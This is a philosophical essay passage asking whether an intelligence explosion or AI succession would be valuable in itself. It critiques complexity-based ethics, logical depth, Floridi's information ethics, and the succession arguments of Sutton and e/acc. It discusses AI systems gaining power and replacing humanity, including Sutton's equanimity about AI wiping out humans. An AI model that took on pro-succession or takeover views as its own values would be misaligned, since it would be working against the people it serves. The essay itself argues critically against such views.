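All four views can give reasons against an intelligence explosion. An explosion that kills everyone is the obvious case, but one could also end the undertaking while leaving people alive and comfortable. Suppose machines do all the science and make all the important political decisions. After a century, no human understands the physics behind the heating in their own home, and people who would once have become biologists play games instead. Their welfare might be as high as ever, but Adams's reason would still count against this future because people would no longer be doing most of what he thought they were doing together.

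Danaher thinks that artificial beings could carry on the undertaking for us. He argues that Scheffler's reasons don't require biological descendants, only successors who share our ways of thinking and valuing and are willing to build on our knowledge, art and traditions. He imagines robots like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, that would not catch our diseases or need oxygen, and so could keep human projects going on other planets long after the Earth became uninhabitable. Danaher doesn't want people to stop having children, and thinks biological and artificial offspring could exist side by side.

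He is not very worried about whether these robots would be conscious. He says we can only infer that other people are conscious from their behaviour and by analogy with ourselves, and that we could judge robots the same way. But the analogy is much closer for our own children, who have brains like ours, and a robot that learned to talk by copying people would sound conscious whether or not it was.

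In a footnote, Danaher says it is very important to his argument that artificial offspring are not drastically different from us. Their abilities should be within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, because otherwise they might no longer care about our projects. This is a serious obstacle to using his argument to defend an intelligence explosion. The first machine in Chalmers's series might be a suitable heir, but later ones might be nothing like us. Danaher doesn't show that greater intelligence would make a machine lose interest in human music or mathematics, and perhaps it wouldn't. But someone who wants the undertaking to continue should care a great deal about whether later machines would lose interest, and has no reason to want the series to run as far as possible.

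### What in the explosion would have the value?

In the original pair of futures, the human undertaking goes on equally well outside the computing centre, so it gives no reason to prefer one future to the other. The explosion could itself count as a late stage of human inquiry, since people built the first machine. If so, it resembles an expedition whose members reach the South Pole and then freeze to death, and whose bodies are never found. Some people would still call that an achievement, but probably because of the explorers' courage and their desire to get there, and the machines have neither.

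Suppose someone still prefers the explosion future. If she values the state it leaves behind, with its capable machines and their discoveries, she should like the slow version with human engineers just as much. She should also want to know how long the machines last, because if the state is good, having it for longer is presumably better.

She might instead value the growth of knowledge. We can test this by adapting the mayfly case. In one version of the explosion, each machine studies the previous machine's work and designs a better successor. In another, each machine starts with nothing, and a random number generator happens to produce a better design every time. Both versions contain equally capable machines in the same order. If she prefers the first, she values the way each machine builds on earlier work as well as the rise in capability, and this gives her something to put in the last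 term of Moore's formula.

Building on earlier work seems valuable when people do it. A mathematician who completes a proof her teacher began is carrying on something he cared about, and she understands why it was worth doing. An unfeeling machine that reads a predecessor's files isn't doing that in the same sense. Perhaps inheriting information has some value by itself, but the examples of human scholarship don't show that it does.

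The last possibility is that she values the explosion as an event, because it feeds on itself and accelerates. Forest fires and the chain reaction in an atomic bomb do that too, but few people think a fire is better for its own sake when its spread accelerates. So it must matter what is growing, which returns her to valuing knowledge or intelligence. If she also values the acceleration, she still has to defend that.

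Her best option is probably to say that discoveries have some value, and more when a series of investigators reached them by building on one another's work. This is a real form of process value, and it is easier to believe in if the investigators are conscious. But biologists since Darwin have also built on one another's work, so this kind of value gives her no reason to prefer an intelligence explosion to ordinary science.

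## What would be measured if the value lay in complexity or intelligence?

Someone who values an intelligence explosion for its own sake might say it makes the world more complex or intelligent. To compare two explosions, or to decide what would be worth giving up for one, she needs a way to tell which outcome is more complex or intelligent. Mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have devised several measures she could try, though they devised most of them for other purposes.

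We can try the measures on three records, each a million bits long. The first is all zeros. The second lists the results of a million fair coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For the third, a computer went through a million chess positions in a fixed order and wrote 1 if White could force a win and 0 if not. Suppose there is no quick way to work this out, so the computer had to search through a gigantic number of possible games.

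### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a measure of how unpredictable a source of messages is. If a source produces symbol i with probability pᵢ, its entropy per symbol is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, so a million flips have an entropy of a million bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to predict and has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per flip. A machine that can only print zeros has an entropy of 0. So does a program that solves the same chess positions every time it runs, because it always prints the same record.

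Solis (2022) notes in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory* that Shannon, who was working on communications, saw that engineers needed to worry only about the order of the signals and not about their meaning. Shannon's entropy is also a property of the source, not of any particular record. A fair coin could in principle land tails a million times in a row, and if each tails were recorded as a zero, the record would look the same as the output of a machine that only prints zeros.

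Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, does apply to a single record. It is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a standard computer U print the record x and then stop:

K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

Choosing a different computer changes the answer by at most a fixed number of bits, because any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The zeros need only a few instructions. The chess record needs a program containing the rules of chess and a search method, perhaps 10,000 bits. The coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2<sup>n</sup> records of n bits but fewer than 2<sup>n−20</sup> programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one record in a million can have a program that short.

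The coin flips score highest on both measures by a wide margin. If these measured value, the best library would be one whose books were all random strings of letters. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett concludes that Kolmogorov complexity really measures randomness. Organised things usually contain less information than random ones of the same length, because they have to make sense or do something, which limits how they can be arranged.

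### Logical depth

Bennett proposes measuring an object's logical depth, which is the amount of computation it would take to produce the object from a short description of it. A fossil is deep because nobody can plausibly explain it without a long evolutionary history. Broken glass is not deep, even though its edges fit together in great detail, because one blow of a hammer is enough to explain them.

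In its simplest form, the depth of a record is the running time of the shortest program that prints it. This is too fragile, since a program only a few bits longer might be far quicker. The usual definition therefore allows some slack. In the version that Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, prefer, it is

depth_b(x) = min{ time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − K(p) ≤ b }

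The logical depth of x is the shortest running time of any program that prints x and that we could not compress by more than b bits. Suppose someone claims that a record x came about quickly. Her explanation amounts to a fast program that prints x. If we could compress that program by 20 bits, she is relying on a coincidence about as unlikely as 20 heads in a row, or roughly one chance in a million. b is the amount of coincidence we are willing to accept.

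The zeros are shallow because a short program prints them at once. The coin flips are shallow too, because their shortest program is just a copy of the record with an instruction to print it. A program containing a copy of the chess record would also print it quickly, but it would be about a million bits long, some 990,000 bits longer than the chess program. So the only believable explanation of the chess record is that something did the search.

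| Record | Shannon entropy of its source | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | Very small | Little more than the time to print it |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Little more than the time to print it |
| Chess record | 0 | Perhaps 10,000 bits | The time to search all the games |

This is a much better ranking. Depth also fits what most people would say about copies. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett imagines adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrients. The flask immediately becomes much deeper, but the bacterium's many descendants, which soon fill the flask, add hardly any depth. He has also proved a "slow growth law", under which a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except by unlikely chance.

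No procedure can compute depth for every record. Bennett explains that one can prove, with enormous effort, that an object is deep, but never that it is shallow, because a record that looks like coin flips might be the output of a short program that runs for a very long time. Depth can be estimated for short strings. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) describes running many simple computing machines to find the smallest and fastest that print each string. The choice of b can also matter a great deal. Antunes and colleagues prove that for some series of records, raising b by one bit reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

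### An ethics built on depth

In *Computation and Civilization*, a talk on the history of computing, Bennett (2013) asked whether the theory of computation could provide a "non-anthropocentric criterion of ethical or cultural value". Clément Vidal, a philosopher, and Jean-Paul Delahaye, a computer scientist, think it can. In *Universal Ethics* they propose logical depth as the basis of a morality that any agent could adopt, including a robot or a visitor from another planet. This morality has three rules: preserve organised complexity, increase it, and support whatever preserves and increases it. A composer follows the second rule by writing a symphony. Someone who pays for a music library follows the third, as does someone who helps a government raise taxes for libraries.

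Vidal and Delahaye's theory explains some common judgements rather well. Burning the last copy of a book is worse than burning one of a hundred, because the other copies preserve nearly all of the depth. For the same reason, losing the last members of a species is worse than losing the same number from a species of millions. Vidal and Delahaye also respond to the objection that people often prefer simple things. A man who would rather read an airport thriller than a Nobel prize-winner's novel might still save the prize-winner's novel if each was the last copy and he could rescue only one.

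The theory is harder to defend when applied to people than to books. Vidal and Delahaye admit that, applied strictly, it would seem to make a genius more valuable than an average person. They respond that treating everyone as having equal rights is most compatible with democracy, and so with the efficiency of society as a whole. This may be true, but it makes the case for equality depend on equality's results. If an aristocracy of geniuses turned out to produce more complexity, Vidal and Delahaye would have no reason left to object to it.

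Vidal and Delahaye also leave open how to combine the depth of different things. One could maximise the depth of everything taken together, LD(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ), or the sum of the separate depths, LD(C₁) + LD(C₂) + … + LD(Cₙ). For two identical books, the first is about one book's depth and the second is two. One could also try to raise the lowest depth, the highest, or the product of them all. Vidal and Delahaye think each goal has arguments in its favour, and they rightly say that happiness raises the same problem. The choice makes a large difference to digital minds. If a company ran a thousand identical, contented minds and deleted all but one, the depth of the whole would barely change, but a welfarist would count 999 lost lives.

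People who agree to measure value by depth could still disagree about whether to have an intelligence explosion. It might seem excellent to someone who cares only about the deepest thing in existence, but of little value to someone who wants to raise the lowest depth.

### A trillion hashes

A hash function turns any input into a short string of bits that looks random. Suppose a computer hashes the number zero, then hashes the result, and continues for a trillion rounds, which might take an ordinary machine a day or so. It writes down the last bit of the result after every million rounds, so it ends up with a million bits.

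We assume there is no shortcut, so finding the result of a later round requires computing all the earlier ones. Nobody has proved that any hash function has this property, but cryptographers rely on similar assumptions every day. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explores how the property might be related to logical depth.

The hash record looks exactly like coin flips, but a short program can print it. To skip even one per cent of the rounds, a program would need to have about 10,000 bits of the record stored in it. The record is therefore very deep, like the chess record. But unlike the chess record, which a chess player could learn from, it is of no use or pleasure to anyone, and it is hard to believe that deleting it would destroy anything of value.

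Vidal and Delahaye could accept that the hash record has value. They say that the blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, has great logical depth, and they offer it as a concrete link between depth and intrinsic value. Much of the computing behind the blockchain is also hashing, as computers race to find numbers that meet an arbitrary condition. But Vidal and Delahaye mention the blockchain because its depth makes it almost impossible to falsify. That is useful to people who want honest accounts, but it doesn't show that depth would be worth anything if there were no transactions to record.

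A long enough run of hashing would produce something deeper than any given symphony. So if we accept that the hash record has value, anyone who wanted to increase the greatest depth in the world could do better by filling warehouses with hashing machines than by training composers.

Vidal and Delahaye could instead say that only some computation counts. When they discuss scientific theories, they add that the effort behind a theory has to be "well-formed and well-informed". That would exclude the hash record, but we can't tell from the definition of depth which efforts are well-informed. They would need another standard, such as whether the work answered a question worth asking, and that standard, more than depth, would determine which computation counts.

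Bennett gives an even more awkward example than the hash record. He once found the pull-tab of a beer can on the ground outside a conference hotel. He calls it "trivial and worthless" but thinks it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer, because nobody could explain a pull-tab without a long history of life and industry. When a colleague asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, Bennett said the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much".

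Death is also a problem for this measure. Bennett says a flask of bacteria is probably still pretty deep just after they have died, and becomes shallow once they have decayed. The same should be true of a human body. Vidal and Delahaye say killing a person is wrong because it destroys organised complexity, but by this measure cremating the body would destroy more complexity than the killing did. They can reply that a dead woman will never write another book or raise a child, so killing her breaks the second and third rules. But that gives a poor reason not to kill someone who was never going to add to the world's complexity.

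### Depth and the sealed machines

Depth at least distinguishes the two futures with the sealed machines. In the flat future, the machines keep repeating the same calculations, so a program that did them once could reproduce everything they leave behind. In the explosion future, they presumably leave discoveries that no short program could reach quickly. Someone who values depth can therefore prefer the explosion, even though nobody is better off.

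But she can't prefer it to the version in which human engineers reach the same machines and the same discoveries over several centuries, because depth is a property of the object, not of the process that produced it. Strictly, organised complexity measures the most plausible history of an object, though Vidal and Delahaye describe it as measuring the history of non-trivial steps behind the object. If a random number generator produced the same machines by a fluke, they would be just as deep. So someone who values how each machine builds on the last one's work can't use logical depth to measure that.

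She may also lose her reason to prefer the explosion future if depth is measured only at the end. Bennett describes a simple simulated system that becomes deeper for a long time and then shallow again, because evidence of its history gradually disappears. Once the sealed machines have rusted and their memories have faded, the explosion future may contain no more depth than the flat one. She could instead add up the depth present in each year, but then a deep object would gain value just by sitting in a cupboard.

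Physicists have also proposed a measure called thermodynamic depth, which does depend on the actual history. According to Bennett, an igneous rock would have a lot of it because so much energy dissipated while the rock formed, even though a computer could reproduce the result quickly. Thermodynamic depth therefore measures a process, but hardly anything that makes a process admirable.

### Energy instead of computation

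The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by energy. He takes the energy that flows through a system each second and divides it by the system's mass:

Φₘ = energy per second / mass

Chaisson's figures, in ergs per second per gram, are about 2 for the Sun, 900 for plants, 150,000 for human brains (about 15 watts per kilogram), and ten billion or more for computer chips. The Sun's figure is low because, although it gives out a vast amount of energy, it is also extremely heavy. Chaisson uses the rising figures to describe the growth of complexity since the Big Bang, not as a measure of value.

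Power per unit of mass would be a bad measure of value. The heating element in a kettle might use 2,000 watts and weigh 200 grams, which would give it a score more than 600 times that of a human brain. Efficiency would also lower a machine's score. If engineers halved a chip's power use without changing its mass or its results, its score would halve.

Vidal and Delahaye reject energy rate density even as a measure of complexity. They point out that the number of computations a machine can do with a given amount of energy has doubled about every year and a half since the 1960s, so energy is a poor guide to computation. By this measure, a painting would have zero complexity, because no energy flows through it. And complicated patterns can develop in Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, although energy plays no part in the rules.

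### Floridi's information ethics

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, builds an ethics on information without trying to give a formula for value. He describes everything that exists, from a person to a pebble, as an informational object, and he calls the totality of these objects the infosphere. Each of them has at least some minimal moral worth, just by being what it is. Floridi's four principles, which he numbers from zero, come to this:

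- Principle 0: we ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere.
- Principle 1: we ought to prevent entropy in the infosphere.
- Principle 2: we ought to remove entropy from the infosphere.
- Principle 3: we ought to promote the flourishing of informational objects and of the infosphere as a whole.

Floridi uses "entropy" to mean the destruction, corruption or impoverishment of informational objects. This differs from both Shannon's entropy and the entropy of physics. For the latter, Solis gives Boltzmann's formula S = k log W, where k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic arrangements that would leave a system in the same overall state. A vandal who wipes a library's hard disk by filling it with zeros increases entropy in Floridi's sense but lowers it in Shannon's, because a string of zeros is completely predictable.

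In 2004 the philosopher Kenneth Himma argued that Floridi had not shown that things have moral worth simply as informational objects, and that the claim is implausible by ordinary moral standards. Describing a pebble as a bundle of data gives us no obvious reason to respect it. Philip Brey made a similar criticism in 2008 and proposed instead that many lifeless things deserve respect because of their actual or possible importance to people, whether practical or emotional. This change would preserve much of Floridi's theory, but it would make the worth of things depend on people again.

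Floridi answers that things as such have minimal worth, which other considerations can override, so nobody has to save a pebble instead of a child. Like Callicott, he argues that moral concern has been widening, and he sees no good reason to stop before it includes everything that exists. But a pebble doesn't feel pain like a hen or need water like a tree, and it is hard to say what would be bad for it.

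The reply about minimal worth makes Floridi's view less strange, but also less useful for judging an intelligence explosion. By his principles, an explosion is good if it enriches the infosphere and bad if it destroys much of it. It would probably do some of both, and Floridi offers no way to weigh the enrichment against the destruction.

Solis, a physician who lists Floridi among his forerunners, tries to be more selective. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who called disorganisation the scientist's "arch enemy", but his own rule is to perpetuate and enhance only "net positive" deep information, and he excludes complex systems that damage the wider landscape of complexity. He thinks complex systems have intrinsic value, whereas objects with deep meaning can have instrumental value for those who use them. Solis can probably dismiss the hash record, because it isn't a complex system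 in the way that a forest is and it means nothing to anyone. Vidal and Delahaye deliberately leave meaning out of their theory to keep it mathematical, so they can't appeal to the record's lack of meaning.

### Absurd maxima

People in the technology industry sometimes say that complexity is obviously what matters, since brains and societies are so complex. A simple objection is to ask what the world would be like if the chosen quantity were maximized. Kolmogorov complexity is highest when everything is random noise, and physical entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas. Some people respond that they meant negentropy, the opposite of entropy, but that would be highest in a universe at absolute zero, where nothing moves.

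Logical depth is no better as a measure of value. Bennett describes a program that would find a provably deep record by running every possible computation up to some enormous number of steps, then printing the first record that those computations were very unlikely to produce. Such a record is notable only for how long it takes to find. On energy rate density, a nuclear bomb at the instant of detonation would score higher than almost anything else.

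Intelligence may seem to escape this objection only because nobody has defined it precisely enough to work out what its maximum would be. Daniel Faggella, who wants AI to be a worthy successor to humanity, values what he calls "potentia", and the same goes for that. If someone did define intelligence mathematically, its maximum might be just as silly.

In fact, there is a mathematical definition. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring the intelligence of an agent π by

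Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here μ stands for each environment that a computer could simulate, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K is Kolmogorov complexity, which gives simpler environments more weight. The agent with the highest possible score would be extraordinarily good at collecting rewards, whatever the rewards were for. Such an agent is a less absurd thing to value than a cloud of gas, and people might find it very useful. But it could still be a machine like Muehlhauser and Helm's paperclip-maker, with no feelings and no worthwhile goal, so the definition supports the objection more than it answers it.

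A defender of complexity might say that the same objection would count against valuing happiness, because many people also find the happiest possible universe repellent. That universe might consist of countless tiny minds, packed closely together and feeling only pleasure. But even someone who hates that picture can see that it is good for the minds in it, whereas there is nothing good about random noise.

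She could say instead that complexity is only one value among several. No one who also cared about friendship, knowledge and happiness would turn the world into noise. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a value must be worth maximising above everything else. But it still implies that the hash record has some value, and that we should keep it if storage is free. She could avoid this by holding that depth adds value only to things that are already good for another reason. A proof, for example, might be better for having been hard to find. But then depth couldn't explain why an explosion among unfeeling machines was good in the first place.

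Another possibility is that complexity is good only within a certain range. This seems right for music. A single note held for an hour is dull, and so is an hour of static, while most of the music people love lies somewhere in between. But the range presumably depends on the listeners, who enjoy patterns they can partly follow, and a creature with a better memory might enjoy pieces that sound like static to us. The hash record is also a problem for this view. An ordinary computer could make one by tomorrow, so the record's depth isn't extreme and might well be within the range of things we value.

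The most promising reply is that complexity is evidence of value but is not valuable in itself. Bennett designed logical depth to measure the evidence an object contains of a long history, and in our part of the universe, things with long and complicated histories include people, whales, cathedrals and proofs. Vidal and Delahaye allow for something similar when they say that organised complexity could explain why people value what they do, without being the standard for what they ought to value. Like any other evidence, though, complexity can be present without the thing it usually indicates. This would soon happen if governments paid people to produce depth, because hashing is a much easier way to produce it than composing.

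Suppose astronomers picked up a very deep signal from another star. They would be right to be excited, since it might mean somebody was there. If they then found that it came from an abandoned machine hashing the number zero, they would want to know who had built the machine and what had happened to them. Few would care whether the signal continued, though it would be just as deep as before.

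## Does a trend in the history of the universe give a reason to promote it?

The universe could have a trend toward greater intelligence without that trend giving anyone a reason to promote it. The people who come closest to valuing an intelligence explosion for its own sake usually appeal to such a trend rather than to a formula for the explosion's value. They say that matter gave rise to life, life gave rise to minds, and minds are now building machines that think. They want us to welcome the next step, and some of them want us to speed it up.

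### Sutton's two arguments

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on machines that learn by trial and error. He believes both that AI will succeed humanity and that we should be proud of it, and he argues for the two claims separately. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him about succession, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable:

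1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

So power will pass to AI systems, or to humans whose abilities AI has increased. None of these steps implies that this would be good, and Sutton says it could turn out well or badly.

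Sutton's first reason for welcoming it is that people have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building one would be a triumph. He calls this reason "human-centric" and offers another from the point of view of the universe. Plants, animals and people are replicators. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. Designers understand what they make and can change it deliberately, and the minds they design can design others. He calls this change from replication to design one of the four great stages of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed things.

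This gives him no reason to prefer an intelligence explosion to a slower future in which human engineers build every generation of machines, because both replace replication with design. He might even have a reason to prefer the slower future, since part of what he admires about design is that "we" understand the result. After a few generations of machines designing machines, people might understand the machines' minds no better than parents understand a baby's.

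Elsewhere Sutton seems to care more about minds than about design. He told Jacobin (*Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024) that our understanding, our intelligence and "our consciousness, if you will" can go on "without meat humans". If the survival of consciousness is what matters, his view is closer to Derek Shiller's argument for happier successors than to a belief in process value. In the same article, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accused people like Sutton of "playing dice with humanity's future" and said he thought this should be a crime.

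Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay whose writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity. He replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". One can agree and still object to killing people, since hardly anyone thinks murder is wrong because it destroys the victim's DNA.

### The "will of the universe"

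Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Two of its founders, writing as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, base it on physics. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, that matter can rearrange itself in ways that extract more energy from its surroundings. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy. In their account, life spreads because more organisms use up free energy faster. Intelligence, they say, helps organisms find more of it, and markets do the same for civilisations.

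They therefore want to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean a "thermodynamic bias" towards bigger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they don't mind whether those civilisations consist of people.

The word "exponentially" comes from a real result in physics, the fluctuation theorem. In the version that Gavin Crooks proved in 1999,

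P(σ) / P<sub>reverse</sub>(−σ) = e<sup>σ</sup>

Here σ is the entropy a process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. The top of the fraction is the probability that the process produces that much entropy, and the bottom is the probability that the reverse process lowers entropy by the same amount. If σ is 20, the ratio is about 485 million to one. When an egg breaks on the floor, σ is vastly greater than 20, which is why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves.

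But the theorem only compares a process with its own reverse, so it doesn't show that a future containing a great civilisation is more likely than one containing a bare planet. England's idea, which goes beyond the theorem, concerns what matter may do under particular conditions, and nobody has derived the growth of civilisations from it.

Even if physics did favour whatever uses up free energy fastest, it would favour stars over people. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Jezos and bayeslord avoid this difficulty by switching from entropy to utility. They first describe matter turning free energy into entropy, but when they discuss the will of the universe, they describe civilisations turning free energy into "utility". A star with no planets produces a great deal of entropy but no utility. Utility isn't a quantity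 in thermodynamics, so the preference for it is a value judgement that e/acc's founders added.

E/acc's supporters make another value judgement when they discuss "zombies", highly intelligent systems with no consciousness. They say we needn't worry about creating zombies because conscious systems would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, and in Bostrom's "Disneyland without children" scenario the opposite happens. If that happened, e/acc's supporters would have to choose between following the thermodynamic bias and preserving what they call "the light of consciousness". Anyone who chose consciousness would be admitting that the trend was never their real reason.

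### Which trend?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, applies the term "major evolutionary transition" to AI in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the last chapter of his book on intelligence. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the term for events in which things that used to reproduce separately combine into a larger whole and can then reproduce only as part of it. The parts specialise in different tasks, and the whole has a new way of storing and passing on information. The biologists listed eight such transitions, including the origins of complex cells, insect colonies and human language. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and industry to the list, and thinks AI may be another transition, in which people and machines form new partnerships.

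He says each of these transitions was "a big deal", but when he sets out the comparison he doesn't infer that AI is good or that anyone should speed it up. He asks whether there will be winners and losers, and whether humanity will survive. He also describes what was lost in earlier transitions. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with baskets of food. Most New Yorkers couldn't survive alone, just as a single cell from your body couldn't. If a nuclear explosion in space destroyed a country's electronics, the Pirahã wouldn't notice, but a modern city would soon run out of food and water. So a transition can be major, and even successful, while making its parts more vulnerable.

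The three stories also disagree about what comes next. Sutton sees replication giving way to design, Agüera y Arcas sees separate things joining into larger wholes, and e/acc emphasizes growing energy use. Engineers could, for example, face a choice between a small, efficient AI that designs each successor from scratch and a huge network of people and machines that copies itself and uses a thousand times as much electricity. The first would continue Sutton's trend and the second would continue e/acc's. Studying the past more closely wouldn't settle which to build, because both trends might be real. There are also trends that nobody proposes to promote, such as stars running out of fuel and distant galaxies moving further apart.

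Some trends don't show that anything is driving them. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the growth of biological complexity to a drunk staggering beside a wall. He can't walk through the wall, so even if his steps are random, he will tend to end up further from it. Life began about as simple as life can be, so random change could only take it towards greater complexity, and most organisms are still bacteria. Agüera y Arcas thinks something does drive the sequence, because better learners also get better at learning, which would explain why transitions now come faster. Gould could be right about the first few billion years and Agüera y Arcas about the last few thousand.

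### From what happens to what ought to happen

Suppose that there is a single real trend towards greater intelligence, and that an intelligence explosion would continue it. It would not follow that we ought to promote greater intelligence without another premise, such as that we ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards. In 1740 David Hume complained that writers on morality move in this way from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be the case, without explaining how.

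Few people would accept the premise that a trend gives us a reason to promote it if someone stated it openly. Iron tends to rust and bodies tend to wear out, but few people would take that as a reason to speed up either process. A reader of the e/acc notes replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body go to newer and younger living things.

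A supporter of e/acc could answer that the universe also favours curing the patient, since civilisations that cure cancer grow faster than those that don't. That may be true, but then the will of the universe includes both the tumour and the treatment, so the doctor has to decide on other grounds.

Herbert Spencer and other Victorians hoped to learn from evolution how people should live. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, objected in an 1893 lecture that the murderer follows nature just as much as the philanthropist does. He thought moral progress depended on fighting the "cosmic process" rather than imitating it.

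Someone who believes in process value doesn't have to make Spencer's mistake. She can hold that the growth of intelligence is good for its own sake, and mention the trend only to point out that something good has been happening. But then she needs a separate argument that this growth is good, and she would need the same argument if intelligence had been declining.

### If it will happen anyway

Inevitability is an even worse reason to promote something, because promoting it is then unnecessary. If succession is certain, it will happen whether or not its supporters work for it.

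Sutton mostly uses inevitability to argue about how we should feel. He encourages people to "think positively" about succession and warns against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first. But the fact that something is inevitable, such as our own death, doesn't oblige us to be pleased about it. Patel accepts all four of Sutton's steps and still cares a great deal about what kind of succession we get. He points out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change was being offered. Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary, so he already accepts a standard for judging successions that doesn't come from the trend.

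The four steps are also less certain than Sutton thinks. The first is that there is no world government, but countries agreed without one to phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Restricting AI would be much harder, because it is more profitable and more useful in war, but Sutton needs to show that any attempt would certainly fail.

The fourth step is persuasive if we compare humans with chimpanzees, but less so if we compare humans with one another. The most intelligent people in a country rarely run it, and Sutton himself observes that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons. Power also depends on who owns things and whom soldiers obey, and the people who now have power partly decide both. Finally, the conclusion covers both AI systems and augmented humans, so it would be true whether future humans had enhanced memories or humans had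 died out.

The founders of e/acc can't think the timing of the process is inevitable, since they want to accelerate it and complain about people who try to slow it down. But those people are part of the universe too, so if governments slowed AI down, that would be as much a product of thermodynamics as anything a start-up does. Jezos and bayeslord would probably reply that cautious civilisations eventually lose to bold ones. Even if that is true, we would still have to ask whether the bold ones deserved to win.

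Believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. An engineer who is sure that someone will build a dangerous system anyway may feel less responsible for building it herself. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that ideologies presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve the pain of thinking about AI's risks. The paper is mostly about how such ideas spread, and less about whether they are true. Its explanation doesn't show that Sutton is wrong, but it does mean that the growing popularity of his view is poor evidence that he is right.

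### What was good about the earlier steps?

A better argument relies on the value of earlier steps rather than on the trend. Something good came into the world when animals began to feel and think. Language was probably another improvement, since it let people teach, joke and make plans together. If these steps were good, the next one may be good in the same way, which would give us a reason to take it even if history had no direction.

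This argument avoids Hume's objection because it starts from a judgement that something was good. It also fits how people think about other decisions. A woman who enjoyed her first three pottery classes has some reason to sign up for a fourth, and that reason is her enjoyment rather than the fact that she has already taken three.

The origin of minds seems good because it produced creatures whose lives could go well. To test whether the transition itself also mattered, we can imagine a universe where only one creature ever has feelings. It feels only pain, for an afternoon, and dies without offspring. That universe has gone from having no minds to having one, which is as great a transition as ours made, but it would surely have been better if it hadn't. A believer in process value can say that the transition had a little value and the pain outweighed it. That may be right, but the example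 doesn't support it. Our own universe doesn't either, because the happy lives in it are enough to explain why we are glad that minds evolved.

So the next step would be good in the same way as the origin of minds only if it produced beings whose lives go well. That might be an excellent reason to create happy machines, but it is no reason to want an explosion among machines that feel nothing, which would be more like the billions of years before minds existed than like their origin.

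She could instead say that each great step has introduced a new kind of value. Bacteria can't conceive of friendship, and we may be just as unable to imagine what superintelligent machines would value. This is probably the most attractive argument for her view. But new kinds of good have tended to bring new kinds of evil with them. Nervous systems made both pleasure and agony possible, and creatures that can love their children can also grieve for them. If we count goods we can't imagine as a reason to go ahead, we also have to count the evils we can't imagine.

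There are also fewer past successes than there seem to be. When chromosomes and complex cells appeared, there was probably nobody around to benefit, so we count those steps as good mainly because of what came much later. Farming did affect people, but it seems to have made many of them shorter and less healthy for a long time. That leaves very few clear successes, and we, who judge them to be successes, exist because of them.

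Many of the earlier steps also left the older forms of life in place. As Antikythera notes, complex cells didn't replace bacteria, and social insects didn't replace solitary ones. If we want the next step to resemble these, we should want machines that live alongside people. But we can't count on the next step following this pattern, because some of our closest evolutionary relatives disappeared.

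### The hominid who said no

Jezos and bayeslord write that if every species in our evolutionary tree had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself", our civilisation would never have emerged. Suppose a hominid in East Africa three million years ago had the power to stop her species from ever changing, and used it because she liked her own kind and distrusted whatever might come after. There would be no music, vaccines or Shakespeare. She seems to have made a terrible mistake, and it seems we would be making the same one if we refused to let AI surpass us.

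The analogy does refute the view that a species may always refuse to give way to something different, however much better the result would be. That view implies that the hominid was right. But one can oppose an AI takeover without holding that view or wanting humanity to stay exactly as it is for ever.

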